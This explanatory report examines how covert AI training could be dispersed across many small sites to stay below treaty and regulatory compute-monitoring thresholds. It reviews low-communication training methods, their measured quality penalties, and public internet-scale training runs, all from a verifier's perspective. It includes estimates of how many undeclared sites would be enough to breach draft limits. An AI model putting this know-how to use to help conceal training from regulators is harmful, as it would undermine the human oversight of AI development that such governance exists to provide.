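# Dispersing covert AI training across many small sites below monitoring thresholds

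## What dispersed training is and why thresholds invite it

Dispersed training is the training of one AI model on chips at many separate sites that exchange data over long-distance links. Developers normally pack thousands of specialised chips into one building, or a few neighbouring ones, because training runs fastest when the chips are close together. Proposals for governing AI rely heavily on this concentration. A building full of AI chips uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, so a government that wants to limit the training of powerful models, or to check that a rival government is limiting it, can start by finding these buildings. A cheater who spread the same chips over many small sites would leave no such buildings to find.

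No treaty limits AI training today, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft of one. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. MIRI has also produced much of the work on how someone might evade such a treaty, including work that criticizes the draft.

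### A limit on the run and a limit on the hardware

The draft uses two different kinds of limit. A training threshold caps the arithmetic that goes into one model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Above the threshold, the law bans the run, or obliges the developer to report it, or puts it under monitoring. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so the amount of computation ("compute") serves as a proxy. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives much the same reason for the thresholds already in law: they pick out potentially dangerous systems early and easily, if imperfectly. The EU AI Act draws its line at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed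 Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

A FLOP total is hard to verify because the only evidence of it is in the developer's own records. Chips are easier to monitor because they are physical objects, and training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of them. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that these "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". Registration thresholds are therefore based on cluster size, and the owner of a cluster above the threshold must declare the hardware to a monitoring body.

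American policy briefly had thresholds for both training runs and clusters. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have required companies to report large training activity and anyone who acquired a large cluster to report its location and total computing power. A law firm's summary, Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster of machines joined by data-centre links faster than 300 gigabits a second. (The order itself had said 100 gigabits, as another firm, Mayer Brown (2024), notes.) Under the rule's definition, a hundred sites joined by ordinary internet connections would have counted as a hundred separate clusters, even if they were working on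 the same computation. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The limits on training compute and unregistered hardware are meant to work together. A run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the hardware's operations per second, so a low ceiling on unregistered hardware should make a forbidden run impractically slow. Scher and colleagues chose their limits with this in mind. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, the most an owner could keep off their register, would need about two years of continuous work to reach the banned level. Under the American thresholds, by contrast, a cluster just under the reporting threshold could in principle have performed 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, or three to six weeks at realistic efficiency. The government would have depended on the developer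 to report the run, and rival states can't count on each other to do that.

But the two-year figure assumes one cluster. Ten such clusters training the same model would need about ten weeks, if the distance between them caused no loss of efficiency. Nobody would have to register any of the ten, so inspectors would not know there was a training run whose FLOP they needed to count. A cheater could therefore hide a breach of the training threshold by keeping each cluster below the registration threshold. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this compute structuring, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting bank transactions to evade money-laundering rules.

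The MIRI draft forbids parties from breaking up a cluster to escape registration, and it counts chips as one cluster if their owner networks them to perform a workload together. A state that dispersed a training run across small sites would clearly violate these rules, but the violation would be hard to detect.

### How many chips train one model

A language model can be treated as a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds it to the chips in batches. The chips run each batch through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token, and calculate in which direction and how strongly to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. This set of adjustments is called the gradient. The chips apply it and repeat the process with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands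 of times.

The cost follows a simple rule. Each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition, and about twice as many on the way back, when the chips compute the gradient. That makes six, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, has a worked case in INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with chips scattered across continents. It has 10 billion parameters and saw 1 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Nothing in the formula depends on where the chips stand. A cheater who disperses a run still has to do at least as much arithmetic as before, and Kryś and colleagues make the related point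 that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need.

Distance does change how chips exchange data. The simplest way to train one model on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients and all apply that average, which keeps the copies identical and gives the same result as one giant chip processing the whole batch. This requires every replica to send and receive one number per parameter after every step. If the model is too big for one machine's memory, the developer also has to split the model, for instance by placing different layers on different machines (pipeline parallelism), and those machines then pass intermediate results back and forth within each step.

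Expensive chips sit idle when they have to wait for data, so data centres use links of 400 gigabits a second or more. Rahman compares this with a consumer connection of 100 megabits a second, a ratio of 4,000 to one. Developers also keep hardware in one place because repair staff can reach all of it and because chips that share memory recover more easily when one of them fails.

### Five thousand years

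Epoch AI estimated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system with 671 billion parameters, over home internet with plain data parallelism would require roughly 5,000 years of data transfer. The model's developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 235,000 steps with batches of 63 million tokens. At each step, every site has to upload its own gradient and download the average. One gradient at 32 bits per parameter is about 21 trillion bits, and each exchange moves twice that. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so each exchange takes about 8 days.

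Even at a full gigabit per second, the same run would take about three centuries. Finishing in two years would require each step to take no more than four and a half minutes, but at home connection speeds the exchange takes eight days, about 2,700 times too long. Epoch AI also calculated that if sites must finish each exchange within ten minutes, the largest model they can train has around 600 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

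Cluster size looked like a safe thing to monitor because training a frontier model required a large, tightly connected cluster. A regulator who knew about every such cluster would know about every training run that mattered. Epoch AI observes that many proposals for monitoring AI still depend on training over the internet staying far behind frontier training.

The 5,000-year figure, however, depends on choices that a trainer can change. It assumes that every site exchanges gradients after every step, at full 32-bit precision, and that the chips sit idle during the exchange. Low-communication training relaxes all three assumptions. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each replica trains alone for many steps before all the replicas average their changes. This is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, and the resulting model is somewhat worse. The implications for a treaty depend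 mostly on the size of this quality loss and how fast it grows with the number of sites.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold stay harmless. Better algorithms weaken both conditions by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Dispersed training weakens only the first, the need for large clusters. This threat is narrower and probably easier to counter, because dispersed training still requires a large number of physical chips.

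### One party or many

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training over the internet that are often conflated. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant places. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. They sort examples by the number of places and the number of parties. xAI alone trained Grok 3 in one place, OpenAI alone trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and many parties trained INTELLECT-1 across many places. INTELLECT-1 is still an imperfect example of decentralised training, since Kryś and colleagues say no project has yet done away with central coordination entirely. Engineers have long used "distributed" more broadly, for any training on more than one chip, which now covers every large model.

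A state that cheats on a treaty in this way is doing distributed training, with the extra condition that each site stays small enough to escape registration. Epoch AI names three extra burdens of training over the internet: slow links, a mixed and unreliable collection of machines, and trust among the participants. Designers of networks open to strangers use cryptographic proofs and mutual checking to guard against bad or faked work, but a government that runs all the sites doesn't need to. It can also avoid most of the machine problem by buying matching chips and staffing the sites, which leaves slow links as the main difficulty.

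Epoch AI finds frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that decentralised projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Its doubt is about whether start-ups and volunteers can collect enough chips. A government with a budget and access to chips is not limited in the same way, so the forecast should give little reassurance to a verifier worried about governments.

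Kryś and colleagues worry that a truly decentralised network would have no point at which anyone could intervene. A covert state programme is more vulnerable in this respect because it has a budget, a chain of command and people who know about more than one site.

### The cheater and the verifier

Rahman sets out a threat model, a description of what the developer and the governing body can each do. A well-resourced developer splits its hardware into sites below the registration threshold and does not report its model. The sites communicate over consumer-grade connections of 100 megabits a second, with a delay of a tenth of a second. The governing body searches for them by monitoring internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and it inspects suspected sites. The developer has at most two years. Rahman considers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model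 learns from bulk text, reasoning that it needs the most compute and communication and that a developer who manages it will find the later fine-tuning comparatively easy.

The assumed connection speed is somewhat low, which makes cheating look harder than it would be. As Rahman points out, a cheater who puts hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at a site can afford better than household internet. The assumption of two years makes cheating look easier, because the chance of exposure accumulates for as long as the sites run. A cautious cheater would want to finish sooner, and would then need more chips and probably more sites.

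A developer can be a company or a government, and the two face quite different searches. A private developer has to hide from its own government. Scher and colleagues write that domestic authorities can require owners to report their clusters, examine chip distributors' sales and financial records, interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and send police when something looks wrong. If a company rents its chips from several cloud providers, each provider also has records of what it rented out. The draft treats private citizens who assemble a cluster from loose chips as a relatively minor risk, and asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

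A state that is itself cheating controls those same authorities. Scher and colleagues accept that chip declarations may give too little assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own count. Foreign verifiers then have to rely on their intelligence services and on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place that another party suspects. Barnett adds that a state may hold AI chips at sensitive military sites and refuse to open them whether or not it has anything to hide, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. A government, unlike a company, could also put one undeclared, medium-sized cluster on a military site and avoid the inefficiency of dispersal. And a registry of chip sales that would expose a company might not expose the government that keeps it.

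## Training experiments on how little communication is needed

A dispersed run is practical only if its sites can train for long stretches without exchanging data and still produce a good model. Researchers, most of them at Google, have tested this by training the same model twice on the same amount of text, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with a low-communication method. They usually compare the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. Some papers instead give perplexity, the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 15 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is about the same as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

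### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the method that most later work builds on. Each replica runs on its own group of well-connected chips, and training goes in rounds:

1. Every replica starts the round with the same parameters.
2. Each replica takes H training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
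3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up all H steps, and it is the only thing the replica sends.
4. The replicas average these differences.
5. An outer update applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round. Every replica copies the result and begins again.

With M replicas, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

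where θ_start is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round and θ_m is what replica m has after its H steps. The outer update doesn't simply subtract Δ. It also has momentum, meaning that it carries on part of the movement from earlier rounds. This detail matters a lot, since Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly.

Averaging models after several independent steps goes back at least to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov, and Stich's 2018 work made it familiar as local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm). DiLoCo adapts it to language models. Most earlier work had exchanged data at least every 20 steps, while DiLoCo goes hundreds of steps between exchanges.

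In the main experiment, each replica took 64,000 steps. Data parallelism would have required an exchange at every step, but with H = 500 the replicas needed only 128 exchanges. Each exchange is the same size under either method, with one 32-bit number per parameter, or 600 megabytes for this 150-million-parameter model. A replica therefore uploads about 77 gigabytes over the run instead of 38 terabytes.

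In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the same interval would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At eight days each over a home connection, those exchanges would still take ten years. Longer gaps between exchanges would not alone make that run feasible, even if a model of that size could still train well with them.

### The main comparisons

Most of the evidence comes from three later sets of experiments. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent the model in pieces, at low precision, while training continued. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters to find out how DiLoCo's losses change with model size. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026)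 let replicas run at different speeds and drop out. The table gives a central result from each, plus the result for Charles and colleagues' largest model. The rows use different data, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Parameters | Replicas | H | Data parallelism | Low-communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, 2023) | 150 million | 8 | 500 | perplexity 15.30 | perplexity 15.02 |
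| Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, 2025) | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | loss 2.45 | loss 2.45 |
| DiLoCo (Charles and colleagues) | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | loss 2.326 | loss 2.351 |
| DiLoCo (Charles and colleagues) | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | loss 2.090 | loss 2.096 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Decoupled DiLoCo Team) | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | text benchmarks 70.1 | text benchmarks 69.8 |

The choice of baseline explains much of why the model that communicated less came out better in the 2023 result. The data-parallel run processed eight times the normal batch at every step, which uses data inefficiently. When Douillard and colleagues instead gave the model eight times as many steps with normal batches, it used the same amount of data and compute and reached a perplexity of 14.72, which beat DiLoCo but took eight times as long. The DiLoCo run also had a head start of 24,000 ordinary training steps,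 although skipping these raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

Charles and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning the batch size and learning rate separately for each method, for every model up to 2.4 billion parameters. DiLoCo performed about as well as data parallelism with two replicas and somewhat worse with four or eight.

A 1% gap in loss represents a lot of compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the fit by Charles and colleagues for ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to N, so compute grew as N², and lowering the loss by 1% takes roughly 23% more compute. The 1.1% gap with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters therefore means that about a fifth of the compute was wasted. At 10 billion parameters with four replicas, the 0.3% gap corresponds to about 6%.

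A government that can buy the chips for a training run forbidden by a treaty can probably buy a quarter more of them, so this requirement is only a modest obstacle. The number of extra chips needed could rise if the sites communicate less often, compress their messages more, or grow in number. Each of these changes harms the model in a different way.

### Long gaps between exchanges

During the inner steps, each replica trains on its own data, so the replicas' weights drift apart. The longer they drift, the less useful the average of those weights becomes.

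Communicating less often did little damage in the original experiments. Douillard and colleagues varied H from 50 to 2,000 on the 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and increased perplexity by 2.9%, or loss by about 1%. Giving each replica a different kind of text, which should make them drift further apart, hardly changed the final result.

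It seems unsettled whether larger models tolerate long gaps better. Charles and colleagues tested values of H up to 300 and found that loss rose with H, but less steeply in larger models. In the streaming experiments, with H = 100, the method did slightly worse than data parallelism in small models but caught up as the models grew to 4 billion parameters. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which tested gaps of 100 to 1,000 steps with up to 16 replicas, reports that long gaps hurt more at 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters than at 160 million. Its smallest model used a different dataset from the 600-million one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, it covers longer gaps and more replicas than the work it contradicts, which is closer to what a cheater would need. It wouldn't be safe for a verifier to assume that long gaps will stop a large run.

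### Averaging many replicas

The number of replicas matters more for a treaty than the length of the gaps between synchronizations, because a lower registration threshold forces a cheater to use more sites.

Charles and colleagues have the most systematic data. With eight replicas and H = 30, loss was 3.9% higher than with data parallelism at 35 million parameters, and the gap shrank steadily to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. With four replicas, the gap shrank from 2.0% to 0.3%.

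These figures somewhat understate how much splitting up a run hurts training. DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, but it beat data parallelism at every model size because its outer momentum is useful on its own. A developer training openly on one big cluster could use it too. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, using eight replicas raised loss by 1.5% at 2.4 billion parameters, equivalent to needing about a third more compute. Each doubling of the number of replicas raised loss by about 1.3% in the smallest model and 0.5% in the 2.4-billion-parameter one.

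Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow, but their largest runs only partly support this. The curves they fitted separately for data parallelism and for DiLoCo with four replicas cross at around 4 billion parameters, so DiLoCo should have been ahead at 10 billion. It was still 0.3% behind, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion. With two replicas it was ahead, as predicted. The researchers extrapolated the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them directly, which may explain the shortfall. (*DistP*, a method published in 2026, addresses this problem of transferring settings from small models to large ones.) Even so, there is no measured trend showing that the disadvantage of using many replicas disappears in large models.

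The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found one reason for the loss in performance. The changes that different replicas send are nearly at right angles to each other in parameter space, so averaging them produces a much smaller change. If M such changes all have length R, their average has a length of only about R/√M. With 16 replicas, the shared model moves about a quarter as far as any one replica did. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately, then combined them. In a model of 2 billion parameters with 16 replicas, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. The team still reports slightly weaker results with 16 replicas than with eight, and suggests that larger models and more training data could make up the difference.

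Adding replicas also reduces the number of training steps if the total amount of text and the batch size per replica are fixed. Doubling the replicas then halves the number of steps, and with it the number of exchanges. DiLoCo tolerates the resulting large batches better than data parallelism does, but there is a limit. The 2023 experiments used up to 64 replicas and let the total compute grow with them. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 replicas and 14.96 with 64, so using four times the compute did not improve it.

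*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested 1 to 128 replicas at H = 30 and notes that earlier work had stopped at about 16 to 20. Loss got worse as replicas were added, which is the best direct evidence that the penalty keeps growing well beyond 16 sites. However, the model had only 178 million parameters, and the tests on larger models used fewer replicas, down to eight at 1 billion parameters. Averaging hurts small models most, so the result probably exaggerates the penalty for a large model.

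### Compression

A replica can also send less in each exchange, either by rounding every number or by leaving most of them out.

Rounding the numbers that are sent works well down to about 4 bits each. The streaming experiments cut each number from 32 bits to 4, one for the sign and three for the rough magnitude, with no visible effect on quality. The chips still did their own calculations at full precision. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team repeated the test with eight replicas and 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. A model with 32% higher loss is useless, so simple rounding cuts communication about eightfold from full precision before it fails.

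Rounding the exchanged numbers to fewer bits multiplies the savings from exchanging them rarely. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens, Douillard and colleagues put the total traffic at 441 terabytes with data parallelism and 1.1 terabytes with their method. They estimate that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 53 minutes with their method, compared with 40 minutes if bandwidth were unlimited. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, using 4-bit numbers would cut the transfer time from ten years to about fifteen months.

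Leaving numbers out is riskier than rounding them. In the "top-k" approach, a replica sends only the k largest changes. Douillard and colleagues tried this, setting the rest to zero, and the model was clearly worse than with 4-bit rounding. Small changes often point the same way round after round, and a replica that always discards them never sends their accumulated effect.

Error feedback recovers part of this loss. Each replica keeps a running record of the changes it hasn't sent and adds them to the next round's changes. Suppose one parameter needs to change by 10 in every round and another by 3, and the replica can send only one of them. Without a record, it sends the 10 every time and the second parameter never changes. With a record, the second parameter's unsent change grows from 3 to 6, 9 and then 12, and the replica sends all 12 in the fourth round because it now exceeds 10.

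SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines error feedback with DiLoCo. In each round a replica updates its record e as follows:

e ← β × e + Δ

It then sends a rounded version of the k largest entries of e and subtracts what it sent from e. The factor β makes old leftovers fade, since a correction from many rounds ago may no longer fit the model. The record e also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum, because both carry earlier changes forward. The replicas exchange only these short, rounded lists, so the messages can be far smaller than with rounding alone.

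The effect of model size and replica count is less clear for compression losses than for averaging losses. The 4-bit results hold from 500 million to 2 billion parameters and with two to eight replicas, and they show no sign that losses grow with either. They don't cover dozens of replicas or very large models.

### Slow links, failures and mixed chips

In the original DiLoCo, all replicas stop and wait during each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of the waiting. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges one fragment at a time, so traffic comes in small portions instead of one large burst. The replicas also continue training while a fragment is in transit and merge the averaged version when it arrives. In a model of 500 million parameters with two replicas, a delay of up to ten steps raised loss by less than 0.2%.

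The parts of this method depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tested delayed merging without the fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a delay of five steps, training broke down completely, after about 900 steps in one configuration and about 500 in another. Fragments apparently keep training stable because only a small part of the model is out of date at any time.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets replicas run at different speeds. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever replicas are ready. It can proceed with just one, but it waits a short time for others and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. The team tested this with eight replicas on two generations of Google's own AI chips, where the slowest replicas trailed the fastest by 18%, and then added further random variation. When the syncer waited for every replica, the chips did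 useful work 84% of the time. Without any waiting, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The short wait kept the chips busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

The team also simulated chip failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model. It removed and restored capacity as if there were 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. Data parallelism, even with automatic reconfiguration, would have spent 58% of the time on useful work, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo. The two methods' benchmark scores were practically equal.

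This makes a verifier's job harder in two ways. A cheater doesn't need matching chips, so it can use whatever it has acquired. And if inspectors found and closed one of eight sites, the others could continue with seven-eighths of the capacity. But all the replicas depend on the syncer, which is still a single point of failure in this design.

In the most realistic of these tests, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across eight groups of chips in four US regions. Training ran about as fast as in a single data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. A cheater using ordinary connections might not be able to, which makes the test more relevant to covert training than the team intended.

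### Models too large for one site

Everything so far assumes that each site can hold a full replica of the model. According to the streaming paper, training normally takes about 12 bytes of memory per parameter, with 4 for the parameter and 8 for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so sixteen of them could hold at most about 100 billion parameters, with no room left for the calculations. Just storing DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters and their running averages would take a hundred H100s. Lower precision reduces these figures somewhat, but a low registration threshold still limits the size of model that one undeclared site can train.

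Pipeline parallelism gets around this limit because each site holds only some of the layers. The sites pass intermediate results, called activations, forward and the corresponding gradients back. DiLoCo's infrequent synchronization doesn't help here, because the sites must exchange this data within every step and can't proceed for long without it.

If the layers pass on 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, a batch of one million tokens produces about 66 billion bits at every boundary between sites. Over a connection of 80 megabits a second, each training step would need about 14 minutes to send this data in each direction.

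Ryabinin and colleagues showed in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) that slow connections limit training less as models grow. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes on the order of n³ operations, but sending one means transmitting only n² numbers. Doubling n therefore gives the chips eight times as much work for four times as much traffic, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. SWARM also reroutes work around machines that are slow or have failed.

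Compression is harder here than in DiLoCo, because an error in one site's output passes through all the later layers and accumulates. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Subspace Networks*, also known as Protocol Models, with low-rank compression, which keeps the activations within a small set of directions so that a few coordinates describe them. They report up to 99% compression in both the forward and backward passes without harm to training, which would cut the 14 minutes to about 8 seconds. Models with billions of parameters, trained on cheap chips linked at 80 megabits a second, learned as well as in a data centre with links of 100 gigabits a second. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines this kind of compression with SparseLoCo, whose updates it applies separately to each stage of a pipeline.

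If the result of Ramasinghe and colleagues holds for much larger models, the limited memory at small sites will not keep a low threshold effective for long. The evidence is thinner than for DiLoCo, though. It comes from Pluralis Research, whose business is decentralised training, and from a model of a few billion parameters, which a site of sixteen H100s could train without a pipeline to other sites. The models that matter for a treaty are fifty or a hundred times larger.

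### How close the tests come to a forbidden run

Most of these experiments limited how often replicas communicated but ran on well-managed hardware, and the researchers calculated the effect of slow links instead of measuring it. The experiments are good evidence about whether a model learns with infrequent communication, but weak evidence about whether someone could operate dozens of separate sites for months.

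The developers of the methods also did most of the testing. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tried a variant of DiLoCo on a small open-source training program and found it worse than data parallelism, as the Decoupled DiLoCo Team acknowledges. The team prefers to compare models by benchmark scores rather than loss, which makes small differences hard to see. Its 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text without failures and 70.1 with some. Failures can't improve a model, so differences of a few tenths are noise, and a real decline of that size would go unnoticed.

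One also can't simply add up the harm that compression, many replicas and long gaps between synchronizations each do to training, because these techniques can interact badly. Delayed merging, for example, broke down without fragments. A cheater on slow connections would need all of these techniques together, and perhaps a pipeline as well.

The largest comparison by total compute used the same 5-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens with about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft's ban starts at about 10²⁴ FLOP, about 30 times as much compute, and the EU's threshold is more than 300 times as much. Real training runs over the internet have produced larger models, including the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B. But the efficiency estimates in policy work appear to rest on tests with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas.

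Sixteen replicas may be few or many, depending on the threshold. Ten sites with sixteen H100s each could breach the MIRI draft's limit in roughly half a year at realistic efficiency. Ten is well within the tested range, so such a breach would mainly require the methods to keep working in a model several times larger than those in the table. A run on the scale of today's leading models would need thousands of such sites, and these experiments used at most 128 replicas.

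## Real training runs spread over distant sites

Since 2024, several start-ups have trained language models over the internet, mostly on chips provided by volunteers and sponsors. These runs show how low-communication training performs over real connections for weeks at a time, whereas researchers mostly had to calculate this in the experiments. The runs don't show whether such training could be hidden, because the organisers wanted attention. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B had public dashboards that tracked the training.

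The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says that 30 contributors supplied up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, in at most eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. Nous Research, another start-up, admitted only approved participants to its run, Consilience 40B. By contrast, Covenant AI let anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips join its run, and a blockchain system rewarded useful work, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research split its model, Pluralis-8B, into seven pipeline stages so that people could contribute consumer graphics cards with too little memory to hold a whole replica of the model.

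| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware | Links | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | up to 112 H100s | 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second | computing 83% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer cards | about 200 megabits a second | 63% of an H100 cluster's |
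| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | on average 17 participants with eight or more B200s | 500 megabits a second down, 110 up | computing 94.5% of the time |

The compute figures come from multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For Consilience 40B, with 40 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, this gives about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

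Covenant-72B therefore used almost half the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. The hardware units were also close in size to the 16 H100s that an owner may leave unregistered under the draft. An INTELLECT-1 server had half that capacity, and eight B200s equal roughly 20 H100s.

### Time lost to communication

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps between exchanges, which took 38 minutes, and rounded numbers to 8 bits before sending them. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States. Across three continents it took 469 seconds, nearly eight minutes, and some exchanges took twice as long. Other passages of the INTELLECT-1 report put the global figure at 7 or 10 minutes. The chips spent 96% of their time computing in the American network and 83% in the global one.

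Dispersal overhead measures this loss. It is the number of chips a run needs across many sites divided by the number it would need in one cluster to do the same computation in the same time. INTELLECT-1's chips reached 43.3% of their rated speed without any communication and 36% in the global network, so the overhead was about 1.2. This figure doesn't include any harm to the model's quality.

Unsteady participation delayed the run more than slow links did. The run took 42 days, but 112 H100s at that speed would have finished in about 17 days. It began with four servers, and others joined gradually. Training paused for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new server downloaded the model, and when four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team had to restart from a saved copy. A state using its own machines would also have failures, but it wouldn't have to wait for volunteers.

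Covenant-72B reports much less waiting with a model seven times larger. Each participant trained for 20 minutes (30 inner steps), and the exchange then took 70 seconds. The run used SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes. Participants sent 64 out of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This made the message 146 times smaller.

However, these figures are inconsistent. A 146th of 72 billion 32-bit numbers is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 2.4 minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. Each participant also has to download the lists of up to 19 others, which takes 10 minutes at 500 megabits a second. An exchange of 70 seconds would be about right if the speeds were in megabytes a second, eight times faster than stated. At the stated speeds, the chips could have been computing at most about two-thirds of the time. A verifier should be careful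 about citing this run as proof that household-grade connections are enough.

The download also grows with the number of participants, because each one fetches every other participant's list. With 100 replicas instead of 20, each site would download about 200 gigabytes per round.

The 94.5% figure leaves out other inefficiencies. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report imply that each group of eight B200s did about 4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second while training, roughly a fifth of its rated speed. On average, 24.4 participants sent in updates each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9. It rejected poor or suspicious work, and it kept spare participants so it could quickly replace any who left. Almost a third of the updates were therefore wasted, mostly because the run relied on strangers.

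Avraham and colleagues found that the Pluralis-8B run processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of rated capacity, counting all the chips in the network. A centralised cluster of H100s processes about 6.7, which implies a dispersal overhead of about 1.6. Part of this overhead probably comes from designing for unreliable machines. Each machine discards its intermediate results after processing text so that another can easily replace it, but it must then repeat the forward calculation before computing gradients. This raises the arithmetic from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

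The network handled constant turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines. But only Pluralis's own machines, which had fast and reliable connections, did the averaging. The open runs so far have spread the computation more widely than the coordination. Covenant-72B also depended on a central validator and on one company's cloud storage, through which all the updates passed.

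### Quality of the models

Pluralis-8B allows the cleanest comparison between dispersed and centralised training, because the company also trained a reference model centrally. The dispersed model's loss came within a small margin of the reference model's. For the other runs, one can only compare the finished models with those of other organisations, which used different text and settings.

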